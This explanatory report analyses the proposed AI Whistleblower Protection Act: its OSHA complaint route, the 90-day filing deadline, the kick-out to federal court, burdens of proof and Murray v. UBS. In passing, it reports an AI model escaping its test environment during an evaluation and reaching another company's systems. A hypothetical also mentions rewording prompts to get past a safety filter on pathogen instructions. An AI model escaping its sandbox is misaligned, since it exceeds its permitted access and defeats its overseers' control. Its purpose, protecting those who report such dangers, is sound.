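# The Labor Department complaint process and the right to sue in federal court in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

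## What the bill would create and which laws it copies

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a bill in Congress that would bar employers from punishing workers who report certain dangers, security lapses and legal violations involving artificial intelligence. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the Senate version, S. 1792, in May 2025; the House version is H.R. 3460. A worker who lost a job or a promotion over such a report would first complain to the US Department of Labor. If the Department had issued no final decision after 180 days, the worker could move the case to a federal district court and ask for a jury. Nearly all of this comes from earlier laws. Congress wrote the complaint procedure for aviation workers in 2000 and later added it to laws on corporate fraud and money laundering, among others, so there is a long record of how it works in practice.

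*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the events that led AI workers to ask for protection. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, which backed down after press coverage. In June of that year, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, signed an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

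A ban on retaliation would do little for such people by itself. Employers seldom admit that they dismissed someone over a report, so the two sides usually give different accounts. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she had objected to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and denied any link to her concerns. She denies the discrimination. Someone has to collect the evidence in such a case, decide which account is true, and have the power to make the company pay the worker or take her back. The law also has to set how much she must prove and how long she must wait for an answer. Section 3(b) of the bill covers all of this, mostly by referring to older statutes.

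### What counts as a protected report

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". An AI security vulnerability is a lapse in security that could let someone acquire "emerging" AI technology by theft or other means. "Emerging" means at or above the state of the art at the time of the lapse, so poor protection of an obsolete model would probably fall outside the definition. An AI violation can be a breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

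Sayidali and colleagues regard the "substantial and specific danger" clause as the bill's defining feature because it covers risks that no statute yet forbids. They give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, exploited an unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government. Federal law has used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for decades to protect government employees, and courts have not read it to require a catastrophe.

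The bill would help that employee, though perhaps less than its supporters suggest. Read strictly, the definition covers a failure to respond to a danger, not the danger itself. A worker who reports a problem on the day she finds it, before her managers have had time to act, could face the objection that nobody had yet failed to respond. She could reply that the bill also protects reports of conduct a worker "reasonably believes" is a violation. That reply is stronger if she had grounds to think the company was ignoring the problem than if she was the first person to notice it.

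The bill protects reports to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague the worker reasonably believes has authority to deal with the misconduct. It does not list journalists or the general public. The bill covers former employees and independent contractors as well as current employees, and it applies to any business in interstate commerce that pays them, whatever its size and whether or not it is listed on a stock exchange.

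### Section 3(b), clause by clause

Paragraph (1) gives the worker two ways to seek relief: a complaint to the Secretary of Labor, or a lawsuit in federal district court. Although the paragraph joins them with "or," the worker must file the complaint first. The worker can then sue only if the Secretary "has not issued a final decision" within 180 days of the complaint, and not if the employer can show that the worker caused the delay in bad faith. Lawyers call this second step the *kick-out*. The court can hear the case regardless of the amount of money at stake.

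Paragraph (2)(A) applies the "rules and procedures" of section 42121(b) of title 49 of the United States Code, "including the legal burdens of proof", to the complaint. That section is part of the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century (AIR21). The cross-reference brings in a full system of investigation, hearing and appeal, including details that the bill itself does not state, such as a 90-day limit for filing the complaint. The bill makes one change to the AIR21 procedure by requiring the Department to notify each person named in the complaint, including the employer. Notice does not make all of those people liable, because the ban applies to an "employer", which the bill defines as a person who pays the worker for work. A manager who took part in a dismissal may not fit that definition.

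Paragraph (2)(B) governs the lawsuit and lets either side have a jury trial. The worker must sue within six years of the retaliation and within three years of when she knew, or should have known, the important facts. An outer limit of ten years applies in every case. Most people know at once that they have lost their jobs, so the three-year limit will usually expire first. These limits apply only to the lawsuit and don't excuse a late original complaint.

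Paragraph (3) provides the same relief in both forums: reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensatory damages that include legal costs, and any other appropriate remedy. Under section 3(c), no agreement or condition of employment can waive or alter the worker's rights. This includes any agreement that would require her to go through arbitration or mediation before seeking relief under section 3(b).

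### The route of a complaint

The bill names only the Secretary of Labor, but other officials in the Department handle such cases. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA's) *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under the Anti-Money Laundering Act* (2025) describes how they currently divide the work under a very similar statute. OSHA receives and investigates complaints, administrative law judges (ALJs) within the Department hold hearings, and the Administrative Review Board (ARB) hears appeals from the judges' decisions on the Secretary's behalf. If enacted, the AI bill would almost certainly follow the same arrangement.

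The case begins when the worker files a complaint with OSHA, which notifies the employer and anyone else named in it of the allegations, the substance of the supporting evidence, and their rights during the investigation. Before going further, OSHA checks whether the complaint and an interview with the worker together make an initial case that the worker's report was a *contributing factor* in the punishment, meaning that it played some part in the decision. The employer can end the investigation at this point by showing that it would have done the same thing without the report. It must show this by clear and convincing evidence (a higher standard than "more likely than not"). Otherwise, the employer can submit a written response and present witness statements to the investigator. The statute allows 60 days for the investigation.

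OSHA then issues written findings. If it finds reasonable cause to believe that retaliation occurred (a *merit finding*), it also issues a preliminary order granting relief. Either side then has 30 days to object and request a hearing before an ALJ, who considers the case *de novo*, meaning anew and without deference to OSHA. An objection suspends the monetary parts of the order but not reinstatement, so in principle the worker returns to her job while the employer contests the order. If nobody requests a hearing in time, the preliminary order becomes final and no court can review it.

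After the hearing, the administrative law judge issues a decision, which a party may appeal to the Administrative Review Board. The Secretary's final order is due within 120 days of the end of the hearing, and the losing side then has 60 days to appeal to a federal court of appeals. The parties can settle at any time before the final order.

The kick-out gives the worker the right to sue in federal court at day 180, but the Department's statutory deadlines add up to more than that. The statute allows 60 days for the investigation, 30 for objections and 120 after the hearing, for a total of 210. That total excludes the time needed to prepare for and hold the hearing, which the statute requires only to be expeditious. The Department could work faster than its deadlines, but it could also meet every one of them and still have no final decision by day 180. For a case that goes to a hearing, the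 kick-out is therefore an ordinary route to federal court and does not depend on unusual delay. The worker can still use it after OSHA issues its findings, as long as a timely objection keeps them from becoming final.

### Where the clauses come from

The sequence of complaint, investigation, hearing and appeal comes from AIR21, enacted in 2000, which gave aviation workers no way to take an undecided complaint to a district court. Two years later, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX). Section 806 of SOX protects people who report fraud at public companies. It adopted the AIR21 procedure and added a right to go to district court after 180 days without a final decision (OSHA, *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under Section 806*, 2015).

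In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act strengthened SOX by extending the time for filing a complaint from 90 to 180 days and giving both sides the right to a jury trial in district court. It also barred employers from using employment terms, including arbitration agreements signed before any dispute, to take these rights away.

The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 (AMLA), which became law on 1 January 2021, has a retaliation provision at 31 U.S.C. 5323(g). Like SOX, it follows the AIR21 procedure but lets employees sue in federal court, with a right to a jury trial, if the Labor Department has not issued a final decision within 180 days. Unlike SOX, it uses AIR21's 90-day filing period and provides double back pay.

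| Law | Time to file a complaint | Kick-out to district court | Right to a jury there | Back pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR21 (2000) | 90 days | None | Not applicable | Single |
| SOX (2002) | 90 days | After 180 days | None stated | Single |
| SOX since Dodd-Frank (2010) | 180 days | After 180 days | Yes | Single |
| AMLA (2021) | 90 days | After 180 days | Yes | Double |
| The bill | 90 days, through AIR21 | After 180 days | Yes | Double |

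The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a campaign page by a group that lobbies for the bill, compares its procedure to those of SOX, the Taxpayer First Act and the auto safety laws. The comparison is fair for this group of laws as a whole. SOX was the first of this line of statutes to include the kick-out, and a lawyer who knows SOX cases will recognize most of the bill. But SOX is not the bill's direct model, and the two differ on the filing period and back pay.

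The bill's wording also suggests that it copies AMLA. Under SOX, according to OSHA, a worker can report internally to a supervisor or to a person who "has the authority to investigate, discover, or terminate misconduct". In one of its clauses on internal reports, AMLA protects a worker who reasonably *believes* that the colleague has such authority, and it also covers reports to colleagues who could "take any other action to address the misconduct". The bill includes both provisions in nearly the same words. Its relief clause also closely matches AMLA's. SOX provides for "all relief necessary to make the employee whole", while AMLA and the bill each list reinstatement with the same seniority, two times the back pay with interest, and compensatory damages that "shall include" litigation costs, expert witness fees and attorneys' fees. AMLA and the bill also forbid the same acts, including blacklisting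 and discrimination in the terms of "post-employment".

A smaller sign is in the kick-out clause. SOX describes the lawsuit as an action for "de novo review", but the bill drops that phrase and lets the worker bring "an action against the employer at law or in equity". The practical result should be the same, since a jury that hears a case for the first time has nothing to defer to.

Not every part of the bill matches AMLA, and some of the differences could matter to an AI worker:

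- AMLA excludes employers that are subject to the separate whistleblower laws for federally insured banks and credit unions. The bill has no industry exclusion.
- The bill names independent contractors as a protected group. AMLA protects "any individual" who makes a covered report, and it was OSHA that spelled out in its rule that this includes former workers and job applicants.
- AMLA contains a clause that preserves a worker's rights under other federal laws, state laws and union contracts. The bill has no such clause. Its silence does not show an intention to displace state law, but an express sentence would save workers an argument.
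- AMLA declares an advance agreement to arbitrate invalid so far as it covers these disputes. The bill reaches the subject through its no-waiver clause, which has the advantage of also naming mediation.

AMLA cases also involve a specialist agency. OSHA sends copies of the complaints and findings to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the Treasury, and the Treasury can take part in proceedings before the ALJ and the ARB. The bill gives no agency a similar role in AI cases. An investigator would therefore have no designated technical agency to consult when judging, for example, whether a worker reasonably feared that a model could escape a test environment.

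AMLA's history suggests that detailed rules may also come late. OSHA published its AMLA procedures in January 2025, four years after the statute took effect. AI workers should not need to wait that long to file, because the bill writes the AIR21 procedure into the statute, but questions of interpretation could stay open for years.

### Where the bill stands

The bill has not become law. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) was introduced on 15 May 2025 and referred to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Its six original sponsors were Republicans Grassley, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz.

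On 24 June 2026 Grassley and Coons tried another route, filing amendment 6115 to S. 4784, the Senate's defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 (Congressional Record, 2026). Congress passes a defense authorization every year, so it is an attractive way to pass measures that might never get a vote of their own. AMLA became law this way, in the defense act for fiscal year 2021. The Senate ordered amendment 6115 to "lie on the table", as it did with the many other amendments filed that day. The order neither approved nor rejected the amendment, and a senator could still call it up later.

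Sayidali and colleagues call the defense amendment's protections "nearly identical" to those of the bill. They credit the amendment with protecting contractors and providing meaningful remedies, but the bill as introduced already covers independent contractors and provides double back pay and reinstatement, so neither point is a change in the enforcement clauses. The National Whistleblower Center lists proposed amendment language from July 2026 as the most up-to-date version, so the wording may have changed since then.

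Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, reported in July that the House had passed its version of the defense bill by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines. In mid-October Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing that version with the Senate Armed Services Committee's. The AI provision can become law this year if the two chambers include it in the final defense act or pass the whistleblower bill separately, though little time remains for separate passage. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and if the bill has not become law by then, it lapses and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

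## Filing a complaint in time

Under the bill, a worker who believes her employer has punished her for a protected report starts by filing a complaint with OSHA. She has 90 days to file, a deadline that is easy to overlook because the only time limits in the bill's text are the longer ones for a later lawsuit. Two groups that support the bill describe those longer limits in ways that could lead a worker to miss the 90-day deadline.

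### Who may file and how

No filing rules exist yet for AI cases. The best guide is OSHA's rule for AMLA complaints, which requires no particular format. A worker can complain in any language, orally or in writing, and OSHA has an online form. OSHA staff write down oral complaints. With the worker's consent, anyone, including a lawyer, can file for her. The complaint should go to the OSHA office for the area where she lives or worked, but any OSHA officer or employee can accept it.

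OSHA counts a complaint as filed on the date of the postmark, the electronic transmission or the telephone call. A worker who learns of the deadline on the last day can therefore still meet it by phone, though she should write down the time of the call and the name of the person who took it.

The bill protects job applicants less clearly than the current and former workers it names. OSHA's AMLA rule includes applicants, but the bill covers only an employer that pays the worker, and a company that rejected an applicant never paid her. An applicant whose previous employer blacklisted her would have a better claim against that employer, because the bill also forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment".

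Outside testers are in a weaker position. AI companies often let independent organizations evaluate a model before its release, and Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026) that these arrangements are often partnerships, not paid contracts. If a researcher at one of these organizations discovered that the AI company had reported her test results selectively, she probably could not bring a complaint against the company, because she works for the evaluator. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone who has access to a nonpublic AI system under a written agreement, and would let them go directly to federal court if a Labor Department complaint does not suit their position.

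### What the complaint must show

OSHA screens each complaint before it investigates. Under the AMLA rule, it checks whether the worker made a protected report, the employer knew or suspected this, the employer then acted against her, and the circumstances suggest that the report contributed to the action. An anonymous report can qualify if the company guessed who sent it, because suspicion is enough. Timing alone can suggest the connection. If a company dismisses an engineer three weeks after she reports a security flaw to her manager, she can probably pass the screening without a hostile email or a witness.

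The complaint should give the date of the report, who received it, what it was about, and what the employer did afterward, though the worker can fill gaps when OSHA interviews her. Because the bill protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, Gitau and colleagues warn that an employer could point to any response, "however cosmetic or insufficient", and argue that the report falls outside the law. A complaint that describes only the danger leaves room for this defense, so an AI worker should also explain what the company did about the danger, or why she believed the company was ignoring it.

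If something essential is still missing after the interview, OSHA dismisses the complaint without investigating. A federal appeals court considering the same test in a law for nuclear workers described this as a "gatekeeping function" meant to keep out frivolous complaints. A complaint that OSHA opens for investigation becomes a *docketed case*. A worker whose complaint fails the screening has the usual 30 days to ask for a hearing. If she misses that deadline, she loses both the hearing and the right to sue in federal court.

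A worker cannot complain anonymously, because OSHA notifies the employer of the complaint, although it redacts material where privacy law requires. The employer then has 20 days to send a written statement and to request a meeting. OSHA protects the identity of witnesses who speak in confidence, but not that of the worker who files. She should write the complaint assuming that the company's lawyers will read it.

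### Why the deadline is probably 90 days

The 90-day deadline is an inference from the U.S. Senate bill's adoption of the AIR21 procedure, which should include that procedure's deadline. Like the bill, AMLA states no deadline, and OSHA filled that gap in 2025 by taking 90 days from AIR21, without treating the question as difficult. The bill's list of departures from the AIR21 procedure also supports a 90-day deadline, because it covers notice and remedies but not a longer filing period.

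The best argument against this reading comes from SOX, which also adopted the AIR21 procedure but set its own filing deadline, originally the same 90 days as AIR21's. Congress would not have needed to write out that deadline if the cross-reference already brought it in. A worker who filed on day 120 could therefore argue that the bill has no 90-day limit, because it contains only the cross-reference.

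She would then have to explain what deadline does apply. The three- and six-year periods cover only court actions, so her reading would leave complaints to the Department with no deadline. A judge is unlikely to accept that when the procedure Congress adopted contains a deadline. Some doubt remains, because OSHA's view does not bind the courts and it issued the AMLA rule in interim form, but there is far too little doubt for a worker to rely on.

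A 90-day filing deadline is short for this kind of law. OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* shows that most of the laws with the same contributing-factor test allow 180 days, including those for nuclear, railroad, food and consumer finance workers. AIR21 and AMLA are exceptions. Section 11(c), the general law on workplace safety complaints, allows only 30 days, but it uses a different test and does not let workers move their complaints to federal court. Congress could give AI workers 180 days by adding a line to the bill's list of departures from AIR21. The amendments that Gitau and colleagues summarize do not include this change.

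### The limits on going to court

The bill's longer time limits apply only to the kick-out lawsuit. That lawsuit "may not be brought" more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after the worker knew, or reasonably should have known, the material facts. Because each limit is a separate prohibition, the lawsuit must meet both, and the last day to sue is whichever deadline comes first.

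On this reading, the ten-year cap adds little, because the six-year limit will already have ended any case that could reach it. Gitau and colleagues describe the limits differently, as six years from the retaliation or three from discovery, "whichever is later", with an absolute cap of ten. Their reading would give the cap an effect, which counts in its favor because courts try not to read a clause as useless. But the bill doesn't say "whichever is later". The False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government, has the same three periods and includes "whichever occurs last", so Congress evidently knows how to specify the later date when it wants to. The cap in the bill may matter only if a judge extends the six-year limit for reasons of fairness.

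The table shows how much the two readings differ for retaliation on 1 June 2027. The later rows could describe a worker whose former employer had secretly blacklisted her.

| Worker learns the facts | Last day to sue if the earlier date controls | Last day to sue if the later date controls, up to ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2027 | 1 June 2030 | 1 June 2033 |
| 1 June 2032 | 1 June 2033 | 1 June 2035 |
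| 1 June 2035 | 1 June 2033, before she knew | 1 June 2037 |

A worker should plan around the earlier of the two court deadlines, but neither is the deadline to complain to the Department. The National Whistleblower Center describes the time limit for filing a claim as "a minimum of three years" and praises it for letting whistleblowers find new work before they publicly challenge a former employer. Three years from the retaliation is the correct minimum for the lawsuit but is wrong for the claim as a whole, because the worker must complain to the Department before she can sue. The Center mentions that requirement but gives no deadline for it, and Gitau and colleagues also list only the court limits. A worker who took a year to find a new job and then filed her complaint would be about nine months late, even though she was still within the three-year limit for suing.

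### A worked calendar

Suppose the bill has become law and an AI company dismisses an engineer on 1 June 2027, without advance notice. She complains to OSHA on 16 August.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2027 | The company tells the engineer that it is dismissing her, effective that day |
| 16 August 2027 | She files her complaint, on day 76 |
| 30 August 2027 | The 90-day period for a complaint under the bill ends |
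| 15 October 2027 | The 60 days that the statute allows for OSHA's investigation end |
| 28 November 2027 | The 180-day period for a complaint under SOX ends, if SOX applies |
| 12 February 2028 | The complaint reaches its 180th day |
| 1 June 2030 | The three-year limit for a lawsuit ends |

This calendar has two unrelated 180-day periods. The SOX period runs from the dismissal and limits her time to complain, while the kick-out period runs from the complaint and determines when she can sue. Each day she waits to complain therefore postpones the earliest possible lawsuit. If she had filed on 30 August, the 180th day of the kick-out period would have fallen on 26 February 2028.

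The deadline of 1 June 2030 does not change, because it depends on what she knew in June 2027. In this example, she has a little under two years and four months to take an undecided case to court. If the case is still before the Department after the deadline, she has to finish it there.

### Common mistakes

Many employers announce a dismissal before it takes effect, and the 90 days for filing a complaint usually start with the announcement. OSHA applies *Delaware State College v. Ricks*, a 1980 Supreme Court decision, under which the violation occurs when the employer has made its decision and told the worker. In that case, a college denied a professor tenure and gave him a final one-year contract. His time to complain ran from the denial, not from the end of the contract. If the AI company had told the engineer on 3 May that her job would end on 1 June, her 90 days would have ended on 1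 August, and the complaint she filed on 16 August would have been 15 days late.

*Ricks* also held that an internal grievance does not pause the filing period. An engineer who is appealing to human resources or negotiating severance should file with OSHA while the appeal or negotiation continues.

A worker may not learn about some retaliation, such as a damaging reference, until months later. Under SOX, the filing period can run from the day she became aware of the violation, while the 90-day period in AIR21 runs from the violation itself. OSHA's AMLA rule narrows this gap by starting the filing period when the worker knows, or reasonably should know, of the employer's decision. A worker who had good reason to suspect a bad reference but did not ask about it could still file too late.

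Employers may also punish a worker in stages. In *National Railroad Passenger Corp. v. Morgan* (2002), a discrimination case, the Supreme Court held that each separate act, such as a demotion or a dismissal, has its own filing period. A hostile work environment, which builds up from many smaller acts, can count as one violation if at least one of the acts falls within the period. Labor Department judges would probably draw the same distinction under the bill. If the company had demoted the engineer on 1 March 2027 and dismissed her on 1 June, her complaint of 16 August would be in time for the dismissal but not for the demotion. She could still cite the demotion as background evidence.

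An employer can also retaliate after dismissing a worker. Sayidali and colleagues explain that workers at private AI companies often depend on sales organized by the company to turn their shares into cash. If the employer excluded the engineer from such a sale in October 2027, it might have retaliated against her again, and she would have 90 days from learning of the exclusion to complain about it. They caution that the bill does not clearly cover the loss of equity, so this claim would be less certain than one over the dismissal.

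The authorities sometimes accept a late complaint by suspending the deadline for reasons of fairness, which is called *tolling*. The example in OSHA's AMLA rule is a worker who mistakenly files with another agency within the 90 days. OSHA "may" toll the deadline in that case but does not have to. In *Xanthopoulos v. U.S. Department of Labor* (2021), an employee who had gone to the Securities and Exchange Commission first and to OSHA too late asked for tolling under SOX. The ARB refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal.

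AI workers could easily repeat that mistake, because the bill encourages them to report dangers to regulators and members of Congress. A worker who has warned a Senate committee about a model has not filed a complaint about losing her job, though she may think she has. Even if her letter mentions the dismissal, she should file separately with OSHA. A related doctrine, *equitable estoppel*, can help a worker whose employer misled her into waiting, for example by promising to reverse the dismissal if she held off filing. She would need evidence of the promise.

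A complaint filed on time can still be incomplete. The worker should list every act of retaliation and name everyone who might be liable, because under AMLA a later lawsuit must rest on the same allegations as the OSHA complaint. For example, a contractor who works at an AI lab through a staffing agency should name both the agency, which pays her, and the lab, which may have ended her assignment. The lab could reply that it is not her "employer" because it never paid her directly, but if she leaves it out of the complaint, she concedes that argument.

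Finally, the same dismissal may support a SOX claim, which has a longer deadline. According to OSHA, SOX applies to public companies, their consolidated subsidiaries and their contractors, so it could cover some private AI companies that work for public ones. The worker's report must have concerned fraud or a breach of securities rules. An engineer who told her manager that the company was misleading shareholders about a model's safety could qualify, but probably not if she warned only that the model was dangerous. If SOX applies, the engineer in the calendar has until 28 November 2027 to file that claim. She could still file it if she missed the August deadline, but she could not get the bill's double back pay. She has no reason to wait, since she can raise both claims with OSHA in August.

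## The investigation and what each side must prove

The OSHA investigator on a docketed case is neutral and does not represent the worker. The worker has to support her case with evidence, but the employer's burden of proof is much heavier.

### From the complaint to OSHA's findings

The employer responds first, in a written statement due within 20 days of OSHA's notice. It will normally give a reason for the dismissal unrelated to the report and attach supporting records. If those records are very strong, the employer can try to end the investigation at this stage under the AIR21 clause quoted in the Administrative Review Board's *Palmer v. Canadian National Railway*. A dismissal letter that was demonstrably written before the report might be enough, but a manager's recollection that the worker was already in trouble probably would not be.

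The worker then has a chance to reply. Under the AMLA rule, OSHA asks each side to send the other copies of what it submits. If one side doesn't, OSHA generally forwards the copies, with private information redacted, in time for the other side to respond. This may be the first time the worker sees the employer's full explanation. If the company blames missed deadlines, for example, she can produce messages showing that her manager moved them. She can also tell the investigator which colleagues to interview and which records to request, and should be as specific as she can.

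The 60-day investigation period starts when the complaint is filed, so it includes the screening and the employer's time to reply. If OSHA's notice reaches the employer on day 10 and the employer takes its full 20 days to reply, the investigator has 30 days left to hear the worker's reply, interview witnesses, read the documents and write the findings. The case does not end if OSHA misses the 60-day target.

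Before OSHA orders the worker's reinstatement, it must let the employer review the substance of the evidence and respond. The Supreme Court held in *Brock v. Roadway Express* (1987) that due process requires this step.

The investigation ends with OSHA's written findings, which either dismiss the complaint or order relief. If either side objects, the ALJ who hears the case generally cannot send it back to OSHA for a better investigation, so if the investigator never spoke to an important witness, the worker will have to call that witness herself at the hearing.

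Under AIR21-type laws such as the bill, OSHA issues the order itself, and a worker who loses at this stage can continue without the Labor Department's support. A worker who wins should also expect to continue without the Department's lawyers. OSHA says it ordinarily will not take part in AMLA hearings, though it may when a case raises important or novel legal issues, as an early AI case well might. Some law-firm summaries of OSHA whistleblower cases say that the Department's lawyers decide whether to sue the employer, but they are describing the procedure under Section 11(c), the workplace safety law, which does not apply here.

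### What the worker must show

The worker must now back up the four elements from the screening with evidence: protected report, employer's knowledge, adverse action and contributing factor.

She must have reasonably believed that the company broke the law or ignored a danger, but she does not have to prove that it did. OSHA, following several federal appeals courts, judges reasonableness by what a person "with the same training and experience" would have thought in the same circumstances. An AI specialist can therefore rely on warning signs that an outsider would miss, but if she misread a test result and most people in her field would have caught the mistake, the company can argue that her belief was unreasonable.

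OSHA's SOX rule also protects an employee who reasonably but mistakenly believes that a violation "is likely to occur". That reading could help an AI worker who reports a danger before her managers have had time to respond. She could argue that she expected them to ignore it, citing how they had treated earlier warnings. The argument is serious because the bill's wording on reasonable belief is close to that of SOX, though no court has considered it.

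Contribution is usually the hardest element to prove, because the employer holds most of the evidence. OSHA's AMLA rule defines a contributing factor as one that "tends to affect in any way the outcome of the decision", alone or together with other factors. The worker's report doesn't have to be the main reason for the dismissal. Nor does the worker have to show that the employer's stated reason is false, since a company may have had a real complaint about her work and still have let the report influence its decision.

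Few workers will have a message that admits this, so the law allows circumstantial evidence. OSHA takes its list of examples from *Hess v. Union Pacific Railroad* (2018), a federal appeals court decision in a railroad case:

- the time between the report and the punishment
- policies that the employer applied to this worker and not to others
- explanations that changed over time
- hostility toward the report
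- a connection between the subject of the discipline and the subject of the report
- whether anything happened in between that would justify the punishment by itself

### What the employer must show

If the worker proves all four elements, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. OSHA describes this as evidence that makes a fact "highly probable or reasonably certain". Proving what it would have done is harder for the employer than proving that it had grounds to act. For example, an employer that could have dismissed a worker for lateness has a weak defense if it had never dismissed anyone else for it.

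Together, the two burdens favor the worker. Suppose the evidence shows that the report played some part in a dismissal, but also that there was a 60 percent chance the employer would have dismissed the worker without it. Judges do not put numbers on these standards, but the figure illustrates the difference between them. The worker has met her burden because the report contributed. The employer has shown that it would *probably* have dismissed her anyway, but it loses because 60 percent is well short of highly probable.

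The employer's standard stays the same throughout the Department's process, while the worker's rises:

| Stage | Who decides | What the worker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | OSHA | Facts in her complaint and interview that suggest the report contributed |
| Findings | OSHA | Reasonable cause to believe the report contributed |
| Hearing | ALJ | Proof that the report more likely than not contributed |

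"Reasonable cause" is a lower standard than the proof required at a hearing, so a worker can win before OSHA and then lose before the judge on the same evidence, even if the investigator made no mistake.

### *Murray v. UBS*

The leading case on these burdens took more than a decade and shows how much their exact wording can matter. Trevor Murray was a research strategist at the bank UBS who wrote client reports on securities backed by commercial mortgages. Securities rules required him to write them independently of the bank's traders. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that two traders were pressing him to make the reports support their business. The supervisor told him to write what the business wanted. Two days before the second conversation, the supervisor had suggested to his own boss that UBS dismiss Murray or move him to the trading desk, though he had recently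 given Murray a strong performance review. The desk did not take Murray, and UBS dismissed him about a month after the second conversation.

Murray sued under SOX, and a jury awarded him $903,300. In 2022, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, overturned the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that Murray must prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in February 2024. According to the Court's summary of its opinion, published in Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), retaliatory intent means something like animus, or ill will, and SOX does not require it. An employer discriminates when it treats a worker worse because of a protected report, regardless of how it feels about the worker. UBS had argued that without an intent requirement, innocent employers would be liable for legitimate decisions. The Court replied that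 the second stage already protects them, because it tests whether the employer would have done the same to an otherwise identical employee who had made no report.

A manager at an AI company can retaliate without any hostility. The manager might like a safety researcher and even agree with her, but move her off a project because her warnings worry investors. Under *Murray*, the absence of ill will is no defense. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, wrote in a concurring opinion that a worker must still show an intent to discriminate, which she does through the contributing-factor test.

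The ruling did not end Murray's case. UBS had a second objection, which the Supreme Court left open: the trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. In the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), two of the three judges agreed with UBS and overturned the verdict again. They found two faults in the phrase:

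- "Tended to" might have let jurors find for Murray because whistleblowing is the kind of thing that gets people dismissed, without deciding whether it had done so here.
- "Affect in any way" might have covered effects that did not help cause the dismissal. If a company consults its lawyers before dismissing a whistleblower, the report has affected how the dismissal came about, but may have had no part in the reason for it.

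The majority held that the report must actually have caused or helped cause the dismissal. It refused to treat the error as harmless, partly because the trial judge had called the case one of the closest she had seen.

Judge Myrna Pérez dissented, and her account of how jurors would have understood the instruction is more convincing than the majority's. Neither side had argued at trial that whistleblowers in general tend to lose their jobs. During deliberations, the jurors had asked whether only the decision-maker's role counted or also the roles of people who had contributed informally. Pérez reasoned that jurors who asked this were clearly thinking about why UBS had dismissed Murray. She also noted that both judges in the majority had used "tended to" in earlier opinions to describe an actual effect in a particular case.

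Murray asked the Supreme Court to approve the broader definition, but on 24 November 2025 it declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). The refusal does not mean the Court agreed with the lower court's decision, but it left Murray without his verdict almost 14 years after UBS dismissed him. His lawyer, Robert Herbst, said in Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower's Jury Award* (2025) that they were as committed as when they "tried the case the first time eight years ago".

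The law now differs by region. The Second Circuit's decision binds federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, but its opinion lists decisions from ten other federal appeals courts that use the broader definition. One of those courts is the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where many leading AI companies are based. OSHA also adopted the broader definition in its AMLA rule, less than four weeks before the Second Circuit rejected it for jury instructions.

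The definitions probably differ little in practice. A worker who can show that her report made dismissal even slightly more likely should win this point under either one. The larger risk is a wrongly worded jury instruction, which can lead a court to overturn a worker's verdict years after the trial. A lawyer in a New York case would be wise to ask for "caused or helped cause", the wording UBS itself proposed.

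### A safety researcher's case

Suppose the bill has become law and a safety researcher at an AI company finds that a new model gives workable instructions for producing a dangerous pathogen. The company adds a filter that blocks the prompts she used and keeps its release date. On 11 January she emails her manager that the danger remains because rewording the prompts gets around the filter. On 22 February, six weeks later, the company dismisses her and eleven other people in a reorganization. The company tells OSHA that it chose the weakest performers.

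Her email is a good protected report because it describes both the danger and the company's response. Her dismissal is clearly an adverse action. Knowledge could be harder to prove if the executive who approved the list had never heard of the email. The jurors in *Murray* raised a similar problem, and the trial judge told them to consider whether anyone who knew of the report had, because of it, affected the decision. If the researcher's manager supplied the performance scores that put her on the list, his knowledge should be enough, even if the executive acted in good faith.

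The six-week gap should get her complaint past the screening. It is weaker evidence at a hearing, because eleven other people lost their jobs on the same day and, as far as anyone knows, had reported nothing. The company's own records would then probably decide the case:

| Record | Helps the researcher if | Helps the company if |
|---|---|---|
| Dated drafts of the dismissal list | Her name first appears after 11 January | Her name was already there |
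| Performance reviews | Her scores fell only after the email | Her scores were low before it |
| Scores of the rest of her team | Colleagues with lower scores kept their jobs | Everyone below the same score lost theirs |
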